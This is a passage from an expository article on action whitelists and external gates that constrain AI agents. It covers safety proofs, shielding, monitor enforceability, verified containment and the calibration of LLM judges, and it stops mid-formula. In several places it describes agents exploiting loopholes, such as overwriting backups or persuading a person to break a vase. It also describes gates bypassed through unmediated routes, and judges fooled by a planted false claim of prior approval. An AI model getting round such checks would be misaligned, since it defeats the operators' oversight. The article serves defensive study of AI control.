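# Restricting autonomous software to trusted actions, and how the safeguard fails when the environment changes

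## What an action whitelist is and what it is meant to prevent

An action whitelist (also called an allowlist) specifies which actions autonomous software may take, and the system refuses all others by default. It can be a list of commands or a rule that describes them. It is meant to limit the harm the software can do when it makes a mistake or when somebody tricks it, including harm that nobody anticipated. The technique comes from computer security, where administrators of shared computers used lists of authorised users to control who could open each file, decades before language models were connected to command lines.

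An agent is software that chooses and carries out actions by itself, such as a language model with tools, a learned controller or a robot. The gate is a component outside the agent that checks each proposed action against the whitelist before the action takes effect. A listed action is one that the whitelist permits, either always or only in stated conditions. The fallback action is what the system does when the gate refuses a proposal or no listed action fits, even if that is only to wait.

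### A server with four listed actions

Suppose a company has an agent look after one of its servers. The whitelist allows the agent four actions: reading the logs, restarting a service (a program that runs continuously in the background), deleting files older than seven days from a scratch folder, and messaging the engineer on call.

One night the logs show that the disk is nearly full. The agent proposes to delete a ten-day-old file from the scratch folder. The gate checks the folder and the file's age and allows the deletion. This frees too little space, so the agent proposes to delete last month's database backups, which are by far the largest files on the disk. No whitelist entry covers backups, so the gate refuses and the engineer gets a message, which is this company's fallback action.

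A whitelist blocks every action it doesn't list, so it can protect a server's backups even if nobody foresaw that the agent might damage them. A denylist instead forbids the actions it lists and permits everything else. A denylist for the same server would start with obvious entries, such as bans on deleting the customer database or switching off the firewall, but it would protect the backups only if someone had thought to include them.

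### Why nobody can finish a list of bad actions

A denylist works in a small enough world. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses tic-tac-toe as an example in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI alignment site Arbital. If the designers forbid a program to play in the centre, they can make sure the ban is complete by checking that none of the remaining squares serves the same strategic purpose.

In Yudkowsky's main example, designers ask an AI to make people happy, and it gives them heroin. The designers add a penalty for heroin. Another chemical does nearly the same thing without triggering the penalty, so they add a second one. Each patch appears to hold until the AI gains new options, and then it picks the option most similar to the forbidden one that the wording of the ban doesn't cover. Yudkowsky expects this pattern under three conditions. First, the system searches for whatever serves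 its goal, so blocking one route doesn't remove the reason for taking it. Second, the domain is rich, meaning that the forbidden action has more close variants than anyone can describe. Third, the designers have no complete definition of a good outcome like the one checkmate provides in chess.

The argument is theoretical. The entry's only empirical support for it is that people respond to new laws by doing the closest thing still technically allowed, and Yudkowsky concedes that law-abiding humans are poor analogies for algorithms. Still, the server clearly meets all three conditions. If the engineers forbid deleting backups, an agent short of disk space could, without technically breaking the rule, overwrite them with empty files or shorten how long the system keeps them.

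Part of the difficulty is that a single word such as "poisonous" can cover an enormously complicated set of molecules. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives the example of a machine that has to make a safe burrito. Showing it a burrito with botulinum toxin, labeled as bad, may teach it nothing about ricin, and an example with ricin may teach it nothing about radioactive iodine. The entry proposes starting from approved examples and drawing a simple boundary around them that lets in as little else as possible.

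A number puzzle in the same entry illustrates this. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category, and 4, 14 and 28 do not. Both "all odd numbers" and "all prime numbers between 3 and 19" fit these examples, but the first rule admits infinitely many other numbers that nobody has approved, while the second admits only 7, 11 and 17. A person can check anything outside the narrower boundary. According to the entry, a powerful enough search might still find a dangerous case inside even a narrow boundary.

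Security practitioners came to prefer whitelists because there were far fewer legitimate programs to list than malicious ones. In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, Marcus Ranum (2005) ranked "Default Permit" first and "Enumerating Badness" second. He recalled that in the early days of the internet, network managers blocked a few services they knew to be risky and let all other traffic through, which committed them to an endless race with attackers. By 2005 a typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his own machine. He thought it absurd to keep track of the longer list.

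Ranum's essay is a polemic supported mostly by anecdotes. In one, he persuaded the owners of a banking website to divert every request that did not match a complete list of correctly formed addresses, and he reports that the site held up well. The counting argument also works only if the list of good things is short. Executives told Ranum that their networks were too complicated for anyone to know every program in use, and he replied that a chief technology officer ought to know what the technology is doing. His answer is fair for a company's installed software but weaker for an agent meant for open-ended work, because a company can list four jobs for an agent that looks after a server but can hardly list everything a general assistant might usefully do.

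### What refusal by default does to mistakes

The classic statement of the principle is in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting stored information. They began from the fact that security is a negative requirement. A secure system must prevent all unauthorised use, and proving that it does would require showing that someone has anticipated every possible threat.

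Every action whitelist relies on the principle of fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965. It holds that a system should deny access unless someone has granted it. The designers of a large system will inevitably give some objects too little thought, and refusing access to those objects is the safer default. Saltzer and Schroeder added that this approach makes errors easier to notice. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse legitimate access, which people notice quickly, while a faulty mechanism for excluding access tends to allow something it should block, which normal use may never reveal.

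The other principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers are most inclined to make exceptions. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since that result becomes outdated when somebody's authority changes. For an agent, complete mediation means that every action must pass through the gate before it takes effect.

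They also wrote that some mechanisms prevent only accidents, because a user who wants to bypass them can. Such mechanisms are often useful but have little value as protection. An instruction telling a language model to keep to four actions is one example, since it depends on the model's compliance. The gate therefore has to be outside the agent, where it does not rely on the agent's cooperation.

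Forgetting an entry does less harm with a whitelist than with a denylist. If the company's engineers forget to whitelist "compress old logs", the logs take up more room than they need to, and sooner or later somebody adds the entry. If the engineers used a denylist instead and forgot "delete the backups", the software could delete them. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Worrying about the Vase* in 2018, said that an incomplete whitelist means "missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior".

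Refusal by default protects only against harmful actions the engineers left off the list. If they list a harmful action by mistake, the gate allows it like any other listed action. Refusing an action can also cause harm when the situation calls for it, as when the disk fills up and the server stops before the engineer has read the message.

Turner's own proposal whitelists effects rather than actions. His agent estimates what each nearby object is and is penalised whenever it changes one in a way the list does not include, such as turning a vase into a broken vase. He tested the idea in 100 randomly generated grid worlds that rewarded the agent only for reaching a goal square quickly. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases, while the agent with the whitelist caused no side effects at reasonable levels of sensor noise. These toy worlds contained only objects the agent could already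 classify, so the result shows that the mechanism works as designed but is little evidence of how it would perform in a real kitchen.

A whitelist of effects catches a broken vase however it was broken, but it also creates a problem that Turner calls clinginess. An agent penalized for every unlisted change has a reason to stop other people from making such changes too. A gate that checks only the agent's own proposals gives it no such reason, which is one argument for listing actions, even though a list of actions may miss some effects. A commenter on *Worrying about the Vase* objected that whitelists can be needlessly restrictive, and pointed to work from Satinder Singh's laboratory in which the agent may ask a person about changing a small number of things not on the list.

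### From approved programs to approved actions

Whitelists are now a routine part of computer administration. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), the standard guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a whitelist as a list of the individual items that a clearly specified baseline permits to exist or run on a system. These items may be programs, email addresses, network ports or other computers. Unlike antivirus software, which blocks only known bad activity, application whitelisting blocks everything not known to be good. The guide also describes a graylist, for items not yet known to be good or bad.

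How the software handles an unknown item depends on its settings. Under strict enforcement, it blocks the item. Under another setting, it asks the user or an administrator to decide each time. In audit mode, it lets the item run and records that it ran, which helps an organisation test a new list but does not block anything.

Sedgewick and colleagues strongly recommend whitelisting for machines at high risk, but consider it generally infeasible on home and small-office computers that nobody manages centrally. It is most practical where the workload stays the same, and it needs dedicated staff to keep the list up to date. Their simplest example is a public kiosk that runs only a web browser and its security software, which is similar to the case of a caretaker of a single server.

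An application whitelist, however, mainly controls whether a program may start. Other controls largely govern what the program then does with its access. An agent is a single program that may take thousands of different actions after it starts, so a whitelist for agents has to check each action individually, and its entries include conditions, like the seven days and the scratch folder.

Yudkowsky has stated the most sweeping version of the idea, in a list of principles he was drafting for an online novel he was co-writing. As he explained in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022), the novel's researchers live in an invented world and work out how to build a powerful AI that performs one limited task without destroying the world. Under the whitelisting principle, every part of the system that draws a boundary, whether inside the machine or in the world outside, should work by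 "ruling things in" instead of ruling them out. A companion principle applies the same restriction to knowledge, so the machine should figure out only what it needs for its task.

The maxim follows directly from the heroin example, and *Nearest unblocked strategy* closes with the same advice, which is to choose from strategies that somebody has actively approved rather than from all conceivable strategies except those somebody has banned. A novel can't test whether the maxim works, though, and one reply under the post objected that a list of principles was the wrong level of abstraction for building such a system.

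### Four kinds of change

The engineers approved each of the four entries on the server's whitelist based on conditions at the time. Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" when the situations a system encounters in use differ from those in which people checked it. Four kinds of change matter for a whitelist, and none of them alters the wording of the list.

- A new situation: the agent restarts a service that is halfway through converting the customer database to a new format, a moment that nobody had in mind when approving restarts.
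- A world that responds differently: another team makes the payment system depend on the same service, so a restart that used to be harmless now cuts customers off in the middle of paying.
- An action whose contents change under the same name: "restart a service" runs a small script, and somebody edits the script so that it also erases the service's stored data.
- A new route to an effect that the gate does not see: the company connects the on-call message channel to a second program that carries out requests, so a message to the engineer can now end in a deletion that the gate would have refused.

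## The safety guarantee and the conditions it rests on

A gate can guarantee that a particular harm never happens, whatever the agent proposes. The proof is only a few lines long, but it relies on six conditions. Most of them concern the world outside the gate and can become false when circumstances change.

### The proof

A state, s, is a full description of the situation at one moment. For the server, it would include how full the disk is, which services are running and whether a database conversion is under way. For each state and action, the environment model gives every state that might come next. There are often several, because other programs and people also act on the server.

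Some states are harmful, such as any state in which the customer database is gone. The safe set, G, consists of the states from which the right actions can still avoid harm forever. It excludes harmful states and those from which harm has become unavoidable, such as when a car is still on the road but going too fast for the next bend. F(s, a) is the set of states that may follow action a in state s. W(s) is the set of actions for which F(s, a) ⊆ G, meaning that every state that may follow is in the safe set.

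If the system starts in G, W(s) is never empty while s is in G, and only actions in W(s) take effect, then harm never occurs. The proof is by induction. The system starts in G. If it is in G after n steps, W(s) contains at least one action, and the gate lets only actions in W(s) through. Every state that can follow such an action is in G, so the system is still in G after n + 1 steps. The system therefore never leaves G, which contains no harmful states.

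In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) make a version of this argument for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Their check on each action may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one. Engineers can therefore use only part of W(s), as long as that part always contains at least one action. On two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a quadrotor, every method tested stayed safe, as the proof predicts for machines whose motion engineers can describe with equations.

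The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses among the actions in W(s), so the guarantee also holds for an agent that has learned badly or that an attacker controls.

### What a fixed list gives up

A fixed list permits the same actions at all times, so it is the special case where W does not depend on s. The proof then requires every listed action to be safe in every state the system can reach, so an action that is dangerous in even one of those states must be left off the list permanently.

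Suppose the server's disk holds 100 GB, harm means a full disk, and the agent takes one action an hour. If it waits, other programs write at most 5 GB. Compiling a usage report adds at most 20 GB. Clearing old scratch files always frees enough space to keep the disk from getting fuller. Every state below 100 GB is in G, since the agent can keep clearing files. Below 80 GB, all three actions are in W(s). From 80 GB, compiling a report is no longer in W(s), and from 95 GB only clearing is. A fixed list could contain only clearing, because an agent free to wait or compile reports at any time could keep doing so until the disk was full. An agent limited to that list could never compile a report, even on an empty disk.

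The same command can be safe at one moment and harmful a minute later. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may upload a harmless status report to an outside website but must not send out the company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into the report file, and runs the same upload command again. The gate must allow the first upload and refuse the second, which no fixed list of commands can do. The Tether system keeps a sensitivity label for every file, raises the report's label when the inventory is copied into it, and checks the label before each upload.

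Most practical whitelists fall in between. The server's deletion entry already depends on the folder and the age of the file. A precondition is a fact about the world that must hold for a listed action to be safe, and each precondition the gate checks brings the list closer to W(s).

### The six conditions

The first condition is that harm must still be avoidable when the engineers switch the gate on. Otherwise, the proof does not apply. The same condition must hold whenever the gate restarts after a crash, because the environment keeps changing while the gate is down.

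The environment model must also include every transition that can happen. It may include extra ones, which make the gate refuse some harmless actions but don't cause it to allow harmful ones. In the disk example, the model assumes that clearing scratch files always frees enough space, which stops being true when the folder is empty. Krasowski and colleagues also assume that the way the world responds to actions doesn't change over time, and they accept that their methods don't apply without an adequate model.

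Tether shows that allowing for extra transitions can lead a system to block harmless runs. If a script reads one file and then writes to another, Tether assumes that data passed between them, even if none did. In tests on two collections of coding tasks, it stopped every attack whose actions it could trace, but it also blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs in one collection and 5.0% in the other. These figures exclude attacks that worked through things it could not trace, such as databases and background programs.

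The induction works only if every possible successor is safe. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses the same induction to prove that a language-model agent stays safe behind a gate. The gate uses a logic solver to check whether the current state, the proposed action and the safety rules are consistent with one another. Consistency shows only that a safe outcome is possible, which is enough in that paper because its model gives each action exactly one outcome. An action with one safe and one harmful possible outcome could pass the same check.

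The gate also has to observe the state correctly, because it computes W(s) for the state it has on record. If an outdated status flag shows no conversion in progress, the gate will allow a restart during one. Some facts have no reliable sensor. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a rule against emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list, where only a fallible classifier can judge whether a text contains personal information.

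Ray tested such gates by running an agent 949 times with each gate and 949 times without one, while attackers tried to divert it. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. With a small language model as the judge, 4 did, but that gate blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. A gate that depends on a classifier makes some errors, so it cannot guarantee safety.

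W(s) must never be empty. If engineers knew G exactly, this would follow from its definition, since every state in G offers some way of avoiding harm. In practice, they use a smaller set that they can calculate, and they must show separately that every state in it has an action that keeps the system inside the set. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that such actions exist. Doing nothing also counts as an action, and it may be unsafe, since waiting at 97 GB could fill the disk.

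The proof covers only effects that pass through the gate, so every effect must pass through it. Saltzer and Schroeder call this requirement complete mediation, and a single unguarded route to the disk violates it.

Finally, the guarantee depends on engineers defining harm correctly. If they define it only as loss of data, the gate may let the agent take the payment system offline, and the proof will still be valid. According to Krasowski and colleagues, engineers often weaken the definition on purpose. In work on self-driving cars, for example, a collision that another driver makes unavoidable may not count as a violation, so a car that is "provably safe" in this sense can still crash.

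The four changes to the server described earlier break these conditions as follows.

| Change on the server | Condition that fails |
|---|---|
| The agent restarts a service during a database conversion | Correct observation, if the gate's record of the state has no place for a conversion |
| Another team makes the payment system depend on the service | The environment model, which lacks a transition that now exists |
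| Somebody edits the script behind "restart a service" | The environment model, which still describes the old script |
| The company connects the message channel to a program that carries out requests | A gate that sees every effect |

A new situation is the least predictable of these. If the gate tracks conversions, W(s) leaves out the restart and nothing goes wrong. But a new situation can also leave the agent with no permitted action, or introduce a kind of harm that nobody thought to define.

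### Which requirements a gate can enforce

In the proof, harm is a set of states to avoid. People often want other assurances from an agent, such as that it will finish what it starts, and a gate may be unable to provide them even when all six conditions hold.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a policy. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". A monitor of this kind observes one run at a time, so the policy must judge each run on its own. The monitor can't see future steps, so it must stop a run that breaks the policy now, even if a later step would have put things right. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet all three requirements are safety properties.

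One of his examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in one that permits both reading and sending. The first file read moves it to the other, in which any attempt to send stops the program. Even this simple rule works only if the engineers have identified every way of sending a message, including any "buried deep within the bowels" of the system.

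Availability requires that nobody is shut out of a resource for ever. It is not a safety property, because access might still come however long someone has waited, so no finite run proves a violation. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it, because the deadline can pass after the monitor stops the program.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), generalized this by separating actions that a monitor can block from events that it can only observe, such as clock ticks and failures. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking the login, but it can't enforce "every request gets a delivery within three time units", because a clock tick breaks that rule and the monitor can't block clock ticks. The gate on the server likewise can't block other programs' writes, so W(s) has to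 account for them in advance, which is why it excludes waiting at 95 GB.

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can hold actions back. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert them later. An edit automaton lets the program continue as if its actions had gone through, but releases them only once the whole sequence is legal. It can therefore enforce rules that allow a complete transaction but not a partial one.

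The method fails when the program needs a real response from outside. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then block the email.

Many of the actions that agents take through tools are irreversible, like that email. Ray's theorem concerns gates that must decide whether to allow such an action before it takes effect. A gate is sound if the actions it lets through never break the policy, and transparent if it never blocks or alters anything in a run that complies. Ray proved that a gate can be both sound and transparent if and only if the policy is a safety property, permits at least one run, and has violations that the gate's rule language can recognise. The theorem assumes that the gate has correct answers to every factual question its rules depend on.

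"Every payment is eventually confirmed" fails this test. When the agent proposes a payment, a transparent gate has to allow it, because a confirmation might follow and blocking the payment would then interfere with a compliant run. If no confirmation ever comes, the money has already gone. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but only if the payment can be delayed. Replacing the payment with another action doesn't help, because a non-equivalent action would alter a compliant run and an equivalent one would be just as irreversible.

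A company can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as allowing no second payment until the first is confirmed. This limits the damage to one unconfirmed payment but doesn't ensure that the confirmation comes. Schneider described a similar limit for a seller who takes money for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until the customer has been served, but it can't make the seller provide the service.

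Ray's theorem assumes that a refusal has no effect on the outside world, so refusing is always safe. The proof by induction does not assume this. The difference matters for the nearly full disk, where a gate can be sound in Ray's sense even if the server stops because the gate blocked the agent from acting.

Engineers can sometimes restore the ability to hold actions back until they are checked. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, applies the changes only if the policy permits them, and holds network requests at a checkpoint. For files, this works much like an edit automaton, but Tether must still either send or block each request to an outside server.

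Schneider's requirement that each run be judged on its own excludes some privacy rules. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free but must not let the reasons for busy periods affect what it offers. Suppose Tuesday and Thursday are both free, and the assistant offers Tuesday if Monday's appointment is an ordinary meeting but Thursday if it is a confidential interview. Either offer is fine by itself, and only comparing the two runs shows that the private reason affected the offer.

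Pandey and colleagues proved that a monitor catches none of these violations if it observes only one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. A cruder gate could block every message once the assistant has read the private reason, but it would also block harmless messages. Pandey and colleagues surveyed six guardrails, none of which compares runs.

### Proving the guarantee for an agent that may do anything

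So far the gate has been an ideal one, whereas real gates are programs and have bugs. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, proved that a particular piece of software around an AI enforces its policy whatever the AI does. They chose PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents from language models. The method has five steps:

1. The engineers fix the types of action that the software accepts from the AI. The verified part of PocketFlow accepts four.
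2. They model the AI as a procedure with no content that may return any action of those types at any time. The proof therefore has to cover everything a hostile AI could choose, as well as everything a well-behaved one would.
3. They write an abstract model of the software together with a policy, and prove that the model obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. PocketFlow's policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace, call only whitelisted tools, and take no more than a set number of steps.
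4. They prove that each step of a more detailed model of the software matches a step of the abstract one, with the same action and a corresponding effect. The detailed model then obeys the policy too. A refused action counts as a step with no effect.
5. They write all this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, which then translates the verified code into the Python program that runs the agent.

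The fourth step is another induction, showing that the two models start out matched and that each step keeps them matched. To apply the result to the running system, Moon and Varshney need one more assumption, which they call effect exclusivity. Every outside effect available to the agent must pass through the checked interface and appear in the model as an event. If the agent can reach the network or the file system in some other way, the theorem doesn't cover what it does there.

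Moon and Varshney call the guarantee "independent of alignment", meaning it doesn't depend on whether the AI has the goals its developers intended. This is correct for what they proved. The proof covers every action the interface accepts, so it needs no assumptions about the AI's training or intentions. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) also treats the language model as an adversary that may do anything, and calls this the strongest position available to a method that doesn't look inside the model.

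The guarantee still depends on a trusted base, the parts that the proof takes for granted. Moon and Varshney list the policy itself, the definitions that link the abstract model to the detailed one, Dafny's checker and translator, the code that turns the AI's raw output into typed actions, and effect exclusivity. They argue that a gap in this base leaves an audit trail and that engineers can repair it however capable the AI becomes. Even if they are right about the repair, a more capable hostile agent is more likely to find the gap before the engineers do. Moon and Varshney recommend running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from anything that gets around the interface.

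The guarantee is useful only if the interface is narrow. If one of the permitted actions is "run any shell command", the proof shows only that the agent runs shell commands, and safety depends on whatever restricts those commands. PocketFlow is a small test with four action types, and Moon and Varshney leave frameworks with dozens of action types to future work.

The policy also applies to the events that the software emits, and the proof does not model how the world responds to them. If somebody moves a file of customer passwords into the workspace, the agent is allowed to read it, and a whitelisted tool stays on the whitelist even if the program behind it changes. The theorem remains true in both cases. Moon and Varshney proved that the software lets through only permitted actions, but the engineers who write the policy still have to work out which actions are safe to permit.

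Alignment still matters for what the agent does with those permissions. An agent that may read files and report on them can lie about what they contain, and Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and manipulation from the method's scope. The claim of independence therefore applies only to a list of forbidden effects, and an agent with bad goals can still do any harm that the permitted actions allow.

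Moon and Varshney's own experiments also produced a proof that guaranteed nothing. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, starting from a template of safety properties. One test agent, which retrieved documents to answer questions, had effects that the template had no fields for. When the language model could see the agent's source code, it left the nearest field empty. The safety condition then applied to an empty record, so it was automatically true. Dafny accepted the proof, and it passed all three checks that Moon and Varshney had designed to catch poor specifications. They propose also checking that each safety condition applies to something that can occur.

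## How an action is judged safe enough to list

Before the engineers add "restart a service" to the whitelist, they need a reason to trust it. They could prove from a model of the server that a restart never leads to harm, which covers all the situations in the model, but only those. They could restart services thousands of times and count the failures, which supports a claim about how often a restart fails. Or they could point to administrators who have restarted services for years without trouble. Such precedent supports doing what people did before in similar circumstances, but it does so less well when the agent picks whichever precedented actions score highest.

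### Computing permissions from a model

The proof by induction requires the safe set G to be known already. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for computing it. The method produces a shield, a gate whose permitted actions are derived from a model of the environment and a formal safety requirement.

The method treats safety as a game. On each turn the environment makes any move the model allows, and the system answers with an action. The system wins if it never enters a harmful state. A program finds the states from which it can always win by elimination:

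1. Start with every state that is not harmful.
2. Remove each state in which every available action might lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat the second step until a pass removes nothing.

The process stops because the number of states is finite. The remaining states form the set G. In each state s in G, the shield permits exactly W(s), the set of actions that cannot lead outside G.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. A state therefore records the water level and how much longer the valve must stay in its current position.

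The level, measured in whole litres, must stay between 1 and 99. The full game has 602 states. The first pass removes the states at 98 litres or more in which the valve must stay open for another second, since 2 more litres could arrive. The second pass removes the states at 96 or 97 litres in which the valve must stay open for two more seconds, because they can lead to states removed in the first pass. Opening the valve at 94 litres could lead to 96 litres with two seconds to go, so the shield blocks it. Opening it at 93 litres leads to 99 at worst, so the shield permits it. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, where the shield prevents the valve from closing until the level reaches 4 litres.

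Nothing is visibly wrong at 94 litres, but closing the valve only when the tank is full would be too late. The elimination finds the last moment at which refusing an action still helps.

Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield blocks no more actions than necessary. It blocks an action only if, in some world consistent with the model and the observations so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent does next. Engineers who want a longer list of allowed actions must therefore supply a more precise model.

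The model can be coarse, but the guarantee lapses if the environment does something the model leaves out, such as the tank leaking faster than 1 litre a second. The construction counts any behaviour the model rules out as a win for the system, because the system only has to work in worlds that match the model. Once the shield observes such behaviour, it permits every action. Engineers who want the system to become more cautious at that point have to build that in separately.

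Software now does much of this work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that calculates the risk of each action, builds the shield and enforces it inside ordinary reinforcement-learning code. The user still supplies the environment model, the safety requirement, a risk threshold and a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. The tools also write the model for one collection of small grid worlds, but Pranger and Könighofer say that building one for other environments can take considerable effort.

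TempestPy defines the risk of an action as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. In one example, the shield permits actions whose risk over 15 steps is at most 5%. But the agent doesn't have to behave safely afterwards, and can keep taking actions with a 5% risk. If each action has an independent 5% chance of causing immediate harm, the chance of harm over 20 actions is 64%. A threshold on single actions therefore doesn't limit the risk of a whole run, unless the threshold is zero.

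### Counting clean trials

Nobody has a model of a company's whole server that is good enough for such a proof, so the engineers will probably test. Suppose that a restart fails with an unknown probability p, independently each time. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5% chance of happening:

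(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

After 3,000 clean restarts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials can't rule out a rate just under 0.1%. An action that passed every trial could therefore still have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of failing at least once in its first 1,000 uses.

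To bring the chance of any failure in 1,000 uses down to 1%, the engineers need to show that the action fails at most about 0.001% of the time, which takes some 300,000 trials without a failure. A test server that restarts a service every ten seconds would finish them in about five weeks. Realistic trials on that scale are hardly possible for payments or messages to customers.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that their conditions resemble those in which the software will take the action. Three thousand restarts of one idle service in a single afternoon provide little more evidence than one restart, and they can't be used to bound the risk of a restart during a database conversion.

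### Testing a gate that relies on a fallible judge

When a gate relies on a judge that can make mistakes, engineers have to test the gate as well as the action. To enforce the rule against emailing personal information, for example, the judge scores each message and the gate blocks those that score above a threshold. Ray gives a certificate for choosing that threshold, based on conformal calibration, a statistical method that assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed.

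The engineers collect n violations that people have labelled, and the judge scores them. For each possible threshold, the engineers count the number of violations, k, that it would let through. They accept the threshold only if (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no higher than the miss rate they will tolerate. Adding 1 to k allows for the possibility that the next violation is missed. If future violations are similar enough to the labelled ones that every ordering of them is equally likely, the chance of missing the next one is at most the tolerated miss rate.

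Even a perfect judge needs enough labelled violations for calibration. With n violations and no misses, the fraction is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% target requires at least 19 violations. Ray tested 23 judges on 35 attack instructions and 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. He repeatedly split the data in half, calibrating on one half and checking on the other. This left only 17 or 18 violations for calibration, so the fraction could never fall below 1/19, or 5.3%. At the 5% target, the method blocked everything for all 23 judges. The certificate was still valid because it limits only missed violations, and there are none when everything is blocked.

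Looser targets did not help much. With Google's Gemma-2-9B as the judge and a 10% target, the gate missed 1% of the violations held back for checking but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. With a 20% target, the estimated miss rate was 13.8%, but its uncertainty range extended to 26.4%, above the target.

Long tasks need even more data. To keep the chance of a miss below 5% over ten actions, the simplest form of the certificate divides the 5% equally, leaving 0.5% for each action, which requires at least 199 labelled violations. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids this division, but then people have to label whole tasks.

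A refusal can also change what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and whose judges make identical errors. After a refusal, one system stops and the other proposes a new violation, so no one could tell them apart using any amount of data collected without the gate. In his paired runs of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without a gate that used a small judge model, and 5 succeeded only with it. For a gate that used a larger judge and blocked far less, the numbers were 29 and 22.

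Attackers can directly break the assumption about resemblance. When Ray added a short false claim of prior approval to the text the judges read, the miss rate at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Engineers can allow for this by calibrating to a stricter target, but only if they know how much an attacker can raise the miss rate.

### What precedent permits

The simplest rule based on precedent is to permit an action only if a trusted person has already taken it in the same state. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, say that this may be enough for a weak agent in a simple environment. In a complex environment, the same state hardly ever occurs twice, so the rule would permit almost nothing. If the environment changes, the precedent no longer shows that the action is safe. A useful rule therefore has to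 specify which differences between the earlier situation and the current one affect whether the action is safe.

Turner's whitelist of effects consists of permitted changes from one kind of object to another. The agent learns the list from examples, such as videos of acceptable changes, and is not penalized for changes of the same kind. For every object, it keeps a set of probabilities, say 90% that something is a vase and 10% that it is a jug. It is penalized in proportion to how much probability moves from one kind to another in a way the list doesn't include. Each listed change has a direction, so the list can permit mending a vase without permitting breaking one. Approving two successive changes also approves the overall change from the first object to the last. This is the agent that avoided breaking vases in Turner's grid worlds.

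The method depends on how the agent divides the world into objects. Turner gives the example of a list that discourages breaking up a tiled floor. If the agent comes to regard the floor as a collection of separate tiles, removing one no longer changes any object into another kind, so the penalty disappears even though the list is the same. The agent would also face no penalty for passing a strong magnet over a hard drive, because the drive is still a hard drive afterwards. Harm that develops slowly enough may also go unpenalized, since the method discounts small shifts in probability as sensor noise.

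The most serious objection in the comments was that the agent would have a reason to interfere with other people, a problem called clinginess. One critic argued that a safeguard should never make a well-behaved AI behave badly, and that this one could, because the agent would try to stop everything around it from changing. Another suggested penalising only changes that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. Turner replied that this wasn't enough, because people react to what the agent does and it would still be penalised for their reactions. But if the penalty exempted everything people do, the agent could avoid it by persuading somebody else to break the vase. Turner himself doubted that the method would work for much more capable systems.

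Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't need a list of objects because it considers many possible models of the world. It gives each model a probability, which it updates as observations arrive. It then selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, and chooses the plan whose worst case across those models is best. It can also hand a decision to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every plan's worst case is zero. The mentor may be a person or a policy (a rule for choosing actions) already known to be safe.

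The main safety result covers any event E that has never happened, provided a program in a suitable class can recognise it. With high probability, the agent never causes E for the first time, although the mentor might. The proof constructs a second model that matches the true model of the world until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Because the two models make the same predictions until E happens, no observation before then can favour the true model over the second one. If β is high enough, the second model is always among those the agent considers, so every plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent then picks another plan or asks the mentor.

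The probability that this holds for the agent's whole lifetime is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

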